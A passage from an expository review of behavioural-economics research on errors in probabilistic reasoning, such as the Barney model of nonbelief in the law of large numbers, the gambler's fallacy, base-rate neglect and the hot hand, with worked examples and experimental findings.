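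Suppose each car is equally likely to be the better one, choosing the better car is worth $100, and each owner's report favours it with probability 0.6. Without information, Barney has an even chance of choosing correctly. A friend's report raises this to 60%, which is worth $10 to both Barney and a Bayesian. The magazine would make a Bayesian practically certain which car is better, which is worth $50. But Barney, with ψ = 10, thinks even the majority of a huge sample has only a 75% chance of favouring the better car, so the magazine is worth about $25 to him. If the magazine costs $20 and asking a friend takes time worth $1, the Bayesian buys the magazine and Barney asks the friend.

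Barney may also pay for data that cannot help him. If he starts out favouring the Lada 3 to 1, the magazine will not change his mind, because its reports will divide about 60 to 40 one way or the other. But he thinks they might divide 70 to 30 in favour of the Volvo, which would change his mind, so he is willing to pay to find out.

The model also helps explain how a single story can outweigh statistics. After reading that 60% of a very large number of reports favour the Volvo, Barney's odds are only 2.25 to 1 in its favour. If a friend then tells him about a Volvo that broke down, and the story is vivid enough to count as three ordinary reports, he will prefer the Lada. A Bayesian who had read a thousand reports, 600 of them for the Volvo, would switch only if the story counted as more than 200.

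Psychologists usually attribute this behaviour to an excessive response to vivid information. But when Taylor and Thompson reviewed the research in 1982, they found surprisingly weak support for this effect, and almost all of it came from studies that compared vivid information with statistics. People in those studies may have given the statistics too little weight rather than the vivid information too much.

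The evidence that people do not want statistics is mostly casual. Benjamin and colleagues point out that few car buyers consult *Consumer Reports* and that public health campaigns work better with anecdotes. People can have good reasons to ignore a large sample, such as differing tastes in restaurants, but this reason is much weaker for something like how often car batteries fail.

### Refusing good bets

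In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would not take an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent under standard expected-utility theory, in which people care only about their final wealth. It makes sense for someone who is loss-averse, who gives losses more weight than equal gains. Economists often put that weight at 2.25 times the weight of gains, and anyone who weighs losses more than twice as heavily will refuse the single bet. But a hundred bets bring an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, so a loss-averse person should happily accept them.

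Many people still refuse them. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) offered three groups hypothetical bets of this kind with smaller stakes. In the three groups, 36%, 34% and 23% refused the single bet, while 25%, 57% and 50% refused repeated plays. Repetition made the bet less popular in the second and third groups.

Barney's beliefs suggest why some people turn down a long series of favorable bets. With ψ = 10, he puts the chance of losing money over Samuelson's hundred bets at 16%. Benartzi and Thaler found a similar error when they asked people about 150 plays of a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents. The true chance of losing money overall is 0.3%, but the average estimate was 24%, and 81% of subjects guessed too high. Barney's estimate would be 19%. Only 49% of subjects accepted the 150 plays, while 90% accepted a single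 bet with the same distribution of total winnings. Most of those who refused the 150 plays would probably have accepted them if they had known the true odds.

False beliefs do not explain every refusal. A Bayesian would refuse the repeated bet, as people in the three groups did, only if he weighed losses more than 32,000 times as heavily as gains. For Barney with ψ = 10, the figure falls to about 15, still far above 2.25. Even someone who thought every number of wins from 0 to 100 equally likely would have to weigh losses about 4 times as heavily as gains to refuse. Showing people the distribution of winnings reduced refusals in the three groups to 14%, 10% and 17%.

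Benartzi and Thaler also found that people respond to the amount they could lose on a single play, even when the distribution of total winnings stays the same. They call this myopic loss aversion. It can explain why people refuse a series of bets, but not why they overestimate the chance of an overall loss when asked directly.

By the same calculation, Barney underestimates the benefit of spreading money over many stocks, because he thinks a large share of them could do badly together. Holding stocks for many years is more complicated, because returns compound. Barney exaggerates the chance of a long run of good years as well as of bad ones, which would make holding stocks more attractive to an investor who did not mind risk. In practice the fear of loss seems to matter more. Benartzi and Thaler found that university employees greatly overestimated the chance that stocks would lose money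 over thirty years, and were willing to invest more in them after seeing long-term returns.

### One sample or many

Unlike a Bayesian, Barney draws different conclusions from the same hundred signals depending on whether he takes them together or one at a time, because he imagines a separate β for each group of signals. Suppose 60 of 100 friends recommend the Volvo. If he updates his beliefs after each conversation, he treats each friend as a sample of one, from which he infers correctly, and he ends up 99.97% sure. If he pools the conversations into one sample, he ends up 68% sure.

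The model therefore also needs an assumption about how Barney groups signals. Benjamin and colleagues consider two possibilities, that he keeps the groups in which the signals arrive or that he pools everything he has seen so far. If he keeps the original groups, a seller can exploit him. Suppose 60 of 100 reports favour the Volvo and 40 favour the Lada. If a saleswoman presents the 60 as one block and the 40 one by one, Barney will put the odds at about 53,000 to 1 in favour of the Lada, whereas a Bayesian would put them at about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the Volvo. This assumes that Barney does not wonder why she arranged the reports that way.

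Experiments do not settle which assumption is right. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2013) reanalysed data that David Grether published in 1992. In one of his problems the rates were 0.8 and 0.2. The first four signals all pointed the same way, and the next four were evenly split, so the second four should not have changed subjects' confidence. But their median confidence fell from 95% to 70%. This suggests pooling, although the fall was much larger than it would have been for Barney with ψ = 10, whose confidence would have fallen from 98.5% to 95.3%.

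Kraemer and Weber found evidence against pooling in 2004. When subjects saw 13 *a*'s and 12 *b*'s as one sample, they gave the higher rate a probability of 56%. When they saw the *a*'s and then the *b*'s, as two samples, they gave it 53%. Someone who pooled the signals would have given the same answer both times. A third study, by Shu and Wu in 2003, found that people on average drew stronger conclusions when signals arrived in larger groups, which neither assumption predicts.

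### The learning trap

Benjamin and colleagues think that people often consider signals one by one before receiving them but pool them afterwards. For example, someone planning to ask another friend thinks about what that friend might say, but afterwards he considers everything he has heard together.

Suppose that each conversation takes Barney a little effort, and that he should continue until he is 80% sure which car is better. As before, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and ψ is 10. After a hundred conversations, 60 of them in favour of the Volvo, he is 68% sure. He expects one more favourable report to raise this to 76% and a second to 83%, so he thinks two more will be enough for him to decide. He asks another friend, who also recommends the Volvo. But he now pools 61 favourable reports with 40 unfavourable ones, and his confidence rises only from 67.8% to 68.4%. He still thinks two more favourable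 reports will be enough, so he asks again.

His confidence would settle at 69% if he could ask an unlimited number of friends, so he may go on paying for advice forever. He will stop if the early reports are lopsided enough. Five recommendations in a row at the start would take his confidence past 80%. After a mixed start, however, each new report has less effect on the total. Barney is more likely to go on forever when reports are cheaper, because he then holds out for greater confidence. As the cost approaches zero, the probability that he never stops approaches one.

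In this version of the model, Barney is wrong about how he will interpret the next signal, so he no longer has a single consistent picture of the world, and the model is not strictly quasi-Bayesian. It also assumes that he never notices his mistake, however often he repeats it.

Experiments in which people pay for signals only partly support the trap. Four studies between 1966 and 1970 found that subjects bought too much information, but two from 1969 found that they bought too little. One of these two, by Pitz and Barrett, also found that subjects who had already seen more signals bought fewer additional ones, even when the evidence so far was equally strong, whereas the model predicts that they would buy more.

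### Where the model goes wrong

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the model is "clearly wrong" about particular sequences. With a fair coin and ψ = 10, Barney gives two heads in a row a probability of 27% and a head followed by a tail 23%, when both are actually 25%. He does this because he takes a first head as a sign that this sample has a high β. People who commit the gambler's fallacy make the opposite error and think a head followed by a tail is more likely.

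Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond say that none of their applications depends on beliefs about streaks, but one appears to. They argue that Barney will overvalue a lottery in which he must match several numbers. If he has a 1 in 10 chance of matching each of three numbers, his true chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, but with ψ = 10 he thinks it is 1 in 220. Matching all three numbers requires an unbroken streak, and the model is wrong about how people judge streaks.

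They think a more realistic model would start from people's failure to see how many sequences produce a balanced sample. Of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses, 252 have five heads and only one has ten. Someone who underestimated this difference would expect too many lopsided samples, even if they judged the probability of each sequence correctly. But such a model would be harder to work with, and it would make very lopsided samples seem too unlikely when the rate is far from one half.

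Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the model also gets the average wrong. Barney's beliefs always average out to the true rate, but when the rate was 0.8, the beliefs Kahneman and Tversky measured averaged about 0.6. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to a separate bias: people treat all very unlikely outcomes as about equally unlikely. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, one head in ten tosses is forty times as likely as none, but they suspect that most people would see little difference. More of the possible outcomes lie below 0.8 than above it, so overrating the extremes pulls the average down. People with such beliefs would find it harder than Barney does to tell a rate of 0.8 from a rate of 0.2, so his 99.98% confidence in that case is probably too high.

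## Benjamin's survey and the tests of the two models

Sample-size neglect alone could explain both Freddy's overinference and Barney's underinference. A person who neglects sample size looks only at the proportion of *a*'s and treats every sample as if it had the same middling size, such as seven signals. Because this model is simpler, Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond considered it before they settled on Barney's.

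Suppose the rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely at first. The table shows how sure each person would be that it is 0.6.

| Signals | Bayesian | Treats every sample as seven signals | Barney (ψ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 *a* | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| 3 *a*'s | 77% | 94% | 74% |
| 60 *a*'s, 40 *b*'s | 99.97% | 64% | 68% |
| 600 *a*'s, 400 *b*'s | Almost 100% | 64% | 69% |

Sample-size neglect gives much the same answers as Barney's model for large samples, but Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond rejected it because it concerns only proportions, while the gambler's fallacy concerns order. Barney expects lopsided large samples. If this came from a belief about sequences, he would have to think that heads tend to follow heads, so after a long run of heads he would expect another head. Real people expect a tail, even after nine heads in a row. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond concluded that the law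 of small numbers and nonbelief in the law of large numbers are separate errors, and that the same person can make both.

In an appendix, they combine the two errors in one model. It predicts correct inference from one signal, too much inference from a few signals, and too little from many.

### Two experiments with coin flips

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin tested whether the same people make both errors. Their first experiment had 104 participants from a food court in Pittsburgh, and the second had 308 students at Berkeley. A computer had simulated a million sets of ten coin flips and a million sets of a thousand flips. For the second experiment, it also simulated a million sets of a million flips. Participants estimated how often various results had come up and could earn small rewards for accuracy.

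The experiments measured four biases: the gambler's fallacy, nonbelief in the law of large numbers, exact representativeness, and the effect on people's answers of how a question divides up the outcomes. Exact representativeness is the tendency to overestimate how often a sample matches the expected proportion almost exactly.

An early version of the paper reported that people put the chance of a head after nine heads at 32% on average. The 2017 version gives the same average for Pittsburgh, or 37% without the participants who seem to have misunderstood the question. The Berkeley averages were between 35% and 38%. The median answer was about 50% in both experiments, so the low averages come from a large minority of participants. At Berkeley, 44% of the students gave the correct answer every time, and just over a third erred only by overestimating the chance of a tail.

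Some participants also bet according to the fallacy. They chose between two equally likely sequences that offered different prizes, so a mistaken belief could lead them to take the smaller prize. At Berkeley, people were 3 percentage points more likely to bet on heads for each additional tail relative to heads in the earlier flips. The effect in Pittsburgh was 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

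Participants' answers to different questions contradicted each other. After nine heads in a row, they thought another head about half as likely as a tail. There are ten ways to get nine heads in ten flips and only one way to get ten, so by that answer nine heads should be at least twenty times as likely as ten. But when they estimated the chances of each number of heads, their answers were roughly right, implying a ratio of about ten.

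At Berkeley, participants also learned that one, two or five flips at random places in a set had all been heads, and then estimated the chance of a head at another random place. For sets of a million flips, their average answers were 45%, 42% and 41%, almost the same as their answers after unbroken streaks of those lengths. A belief that each flip affects the next would not explain this, because flips from random places in so long a series would almost never be neighbours. If the participants thought the coin might be biased, they should have expected more heads.

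No quasi-Bayesian model can produce such inconsistent answers. People can make both errors, but they seem to do so by answering different questions in different ways.

### What people infer from a few signals

Benjamin (2018) provides the best test of the combined prediction in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a survey written for the 2019 *Handbook of Behavioral Economics*. He finds strong evidence for the gambler's fallacy. For example, in one study, a representative sample of Germans estimated the chance of a head after a sequence that ended in three heads. The correct answer was given by 60%, while 21% said less than half and only 9% said more. Benjamin considers research on beliefs about sequences mature enough to use in applied economics.

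Benjamin finds very little evidence for the law's other implication, that people infer too much from small samples. Tversky and Kahneman had relied on surveys of academic psychologists, who greatly overestimated how often significant results from small studies would replicate. But Michael Oakes later found that psychologists made similar mistakes about larger studies, which suggests they misunderstood statistical significance in general.

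Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments in which people see balls or poker chips drawn from one of two containers and estimate which one it is. Benjamin describes their answers with the formula

final odds = (strength of the evidence)^c × (initial odds)^d.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the signals are under one rate than under the other. A Bayesian has c = 1 and d = 1. If c is 0.5, a person treats evidence of 9 to 1 as if it were 3 to 1. When the two containers are equally likely at first, d has no effect, so c reflects any error.

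Benjamin combined 16 papers of this kind. Across problems with equal initial odds, c was 0.20 on average, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. For the smallest samples, the averages were:

| Sample size | Average c | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | More than 1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | More than 1 |
| 4 | 0.52 | More than 1 |
| 5 | 1.06 | More than 1 |
| 6 | 0.67 | More than 1 |

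People underinfer even from one signal, where the combined model predicts no error and sample-size neglect predicts extreme overinference. The estimates for three and five signals are close to 1 and too imprecise to rule out some overinference, but overall people don't infer too much from small samples.

This result is compatible with the gambler's fallacy, which does not have to cause overinference. Suppose someone thinks that, after an *a*, the chance of another *a* falls by a fifth whatever the rate. It falls from 0.6 to 0.48 for one source and from 0.4 to 0.32 for the other. The second *a* is still one and a half times as likely from the first source, so this person draws the right conclusion from two *a*'s. Freddy overinfers because, in his urn, the chance falls by a larger proportion when the rate is low. His belief in fictitious variation depends less on these proportions, because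 the gambler's fallacy alone makes him expect too many mixed records.

Camerer's 1987 market experiment is some of the best evidence on the other side. Participants saw three signals, each an *a* or a *b*, and then traded an asset whose value depended on which of two states was true. The chance of an *a* was 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second. The asset that paid in the first state was too expensive after two *a*'s and a *b*, and the asset that paid in the second was too expensive after one *a* and two *b*'s. Participants overinferred even though they could lose money by doing so.

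Freddy would do the same. If the two states are equally likely at first and all three signals come from one urn of six balls, two *a*'s and a *b* make him 75% sure of the first state, while a Bayesian is 67% sure. But Camerer's result also fits exact representativeness, since two *a*'s in three signals match a rate of 2/3. Across the studies Benjamin combined, people did not infer noticeably more from samples that matched one of the rates, though the estimate is imprecise.

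### What people infer from many signals

The evidence on large samples fits Barney much better. In every study Benjamin found that varied only the sample size, people underinferred more from larger samples. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 problems, two-thirds of the cards in one deck had one mark, and two-thirds of the cards in the other deck had another. When two-thirds of the cards drawn favoured the first deck, the median estimate of the probability that they came from it was 68% for 6 cards, 70% for 12 and 70% for 60. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%.

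Other experiments find that people give sample size some weight. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky told people that the rate of *a*'s was either 0.6 or 0.4 and showed them samples with 3 *a*'s out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Each sample has three more *a*'s than *b*'s, so a Bayesian would always be 77% sure that the rate was 0.6. People were less sure when the sample was larger, but across all the problems in the study they gave its size some weight. Their judgments are closer to Barney's than to those of someone who treats every sample as seven signals.

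Two studies from 1968 tested Barney's reasoning more directly by asking people how likely various samples were and what they would infer from them. In both, people's inferences were close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to their own mistaken beliefs about samples. This supports the quasi-Bayesian method, but the studies had only 24 and 17 participants.

Barney's model cannot explain why people underinfer from a single signal, because Barney infers correctly in that case. Benjamin discusses two further explanations. People may give new evidence too little weight because it is hard to combine with what they already believe, or they may avoid stating beliefs close to certainty. Neither seems able to replace Barney's error as an explanation. For example, someone who only avoided extreme answers would have given the same answer to all four of Griffin and Tversky's samples. Benjamin thinks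 that all three biases probably contribute and that experiments should measure how much each does.

How people respond also depends on how strong each signal is. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, people saw twelve signals, ten of them *a*'s, and judged how likely it was that the rate of *a*'s was the higher of two possible rates. When the rates were 0.6 and 0.25, the median answer was 90% and the correct one 99.9%. When the rates were 0.6 and 0.5, the median answer was 85% and the correct one 80%. In 2018, Ambuehl and Li found the same pattern with single signals. People inferred too much when the rates were close together and too little when they were far apart.

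In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. They suggest that people know which way a signal points but not exactly how strong it is, so they treat weak and strong signals as more alike than they are. This explains responses to single signals better than the models of Freddy and Barney, who both infer correctly from one signal. But it does not explain the gambler's fallacy, and it does not by itself explain why a larger sample should convince people less than a smaller one of the same strength.

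### Base-rate neglect

People also give too little weight to what they knew before seeing the new evidence. This base-rate neglect corresponds to a d below 1 in Benjamin's formula. He estimates d at 0.60, or 0.43 in experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration, people read short descriptions of men and judged whether each was an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that the descriptions came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that they came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any description, the second group's odds that the man is an engineer should be about 5.4 times the first group's. The first group's average answer was 50% and the second's was 55%, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times as high.

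Base-rate neglect can make someone who underinfers look as if he overinfers. Suppose that only 10% of fund managers are good, and that a manager's result is nine times as likely if she is good as if she is not. A Bayesian would put the chance that she is good at 50%. With c = 0.86, Benjamin's average for single signals when people were paid for accuracy, and d = 0.43, a person would put it at 72%. He underweights the result, but he underweights the scarcity of good managers more. Investors who choose managers for good results over a short period may therefore be neglecting base rates rather than following the law of small numbers.

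Base-rate neglect can also produce beliefs like Barney's. When signals arrive one at a time, a person's belief after one signal becomes his prior for the next, and he underweights it again. From experiments of this kind, Benjamin calculates averages of 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d. With these values of c and d, if the true rate is 0.6 and the only alternative is 0.4, a person's confidence in the true rate would keep fluctuating around 59% however many signals he saw, while a Bayesian would become certain of it.

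The examples of the car buyer who never stops asking friends and the dieter who never stops buying potato chips both depend on people pooling signals. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people do not pool signals that arrive separately. Base-rate neglect may explain such cases better, since it limits learning even when people treat each signal separately.

Benjamin sees uses for this research wherever people take risks, such as when they save for retirement, buy insurance, start a business or look for a job. But to apply it, economists need to know whether people are thinking about a sequence or about totals, how they divide up the possible outcomes, and how they group both the signals they have seen and those they expect. There is little evidence on any of these.

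Existing models also leave out much of what people believe about chance. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan asked 471 people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict each flip from the ones before it. Models of the law of small numbers achieved at most 15% of the improvement over random guessing that was possible with these data.

### How expecting reversals leads to belief in streaks

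The hot-hand bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely a streak is to continue. Danish lottery players show both this bias and the gambler's fallacy, which looks like its opposite. Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran found that players placed about 2% fewer bets on numbers that had won the week before. But once a number had won two or more times in a row, players bet more on it the longer its streak was. Players who showed one bias also tended to show the other.

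*The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, explains how the first bias can lead to the second. The model replaces the urn with expected reversals that fade over time. A mutual fund's return in each period is the sum of its managers' ability and their luck. Luck is really independent from one period to the next, but the investor expects the next period's luck to be

−α(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …),

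where x₁ is the most recent period's luck, x₂ the luck of the period before, and so on. The parameter α measures the strength of the fallacy, and δ how slowly the influence of past luck fades. From Rapoport and Budescu's data, Rabin and Vayanos estimate that α is about 0.2 and δ about 0.7. The coin-flip experiments of Benjamin, Moore and Rabin imply a weaker fallacy, with α between 0.02 and 0.16.

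Suppose good luck adds 10 points to the fund's return. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.7, the investor expects bad luck to take away 2 points in the next period. After two such periods in a row, he expects it to take away 3.4 points, and after three, 4.4. He expects a larger reversal after a longer streak, as real people do, and he makes no artificial distinction between odd and even periods.

Suppose all managers are equally able, but the investor does not know this. He sees more streaks than he expects. If he thought a new manager ran the fund in every period, he would have no reason to expect luck to balance out, and he would predict returns correctly. But he knows that managers stay longer, so he explains the streaks by concluding that managers differ in ability and that good and bad ones come and go.

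After a short run of good returns, the investor still expects luck to turn. When it doesn't, he becomes more confident that a good manager has arrived, and after a long enough run he expects the good returns to continue. Rabin and Vayanos suggest this is why investors pay for active management and move their money into funds that have recently done well.

The theory predicts that people will not expect streaks from a coin, because they do not think a coin can become hot. The answers after nine heads fit this prediction. When Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon did not tell people how a series arose, people expected single outcomes to reverse and streaks to continue. Rao and Hastie found in six experiments that people mostly expected longer streaks to continue, except that they expected reversals from a mechanical device with a known rate of one half. When the rate is unknown, however, expecting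 a streak to continue can be sensible, because the streak is evidence about the rate.

Texas lottery sales fit the theory less well. Guryan and Kearney found that shops sold more tickets for up to 40 weeks after selling a winning one. Customers seem to have expected a shop's luck to continue after a single win, without first expecting it to reverse.

In the classic 1985 study of the hot hand, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found that basketball players were no more likely to score after a hit, and concluded that fans and players saw streaks that did not exist. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later showed that a selection bias had distorted the tests. If you toss a fair coin three times, you can calculate the share of heads on the first two tosses that are followed by another head. Averaged over the six possible sequences with a head on either of those tosses, the share is 5/12, or 42%, even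 though each toss has a 50% chance of heads. A player who scores as often after a hit as overall in a short record therefore probably shoots better after hits.

After correcting for this bias, Miller and Sanjurjo found a real hot hand in the original data. It is still unclear whether basketball fans exaggerate it, but there is evidence of exaggeration in baseball and darts. Baseball pitchers and professional darts players have good reason to believe in hot streaks, but they respond to them more strongly than the true effect justifies.
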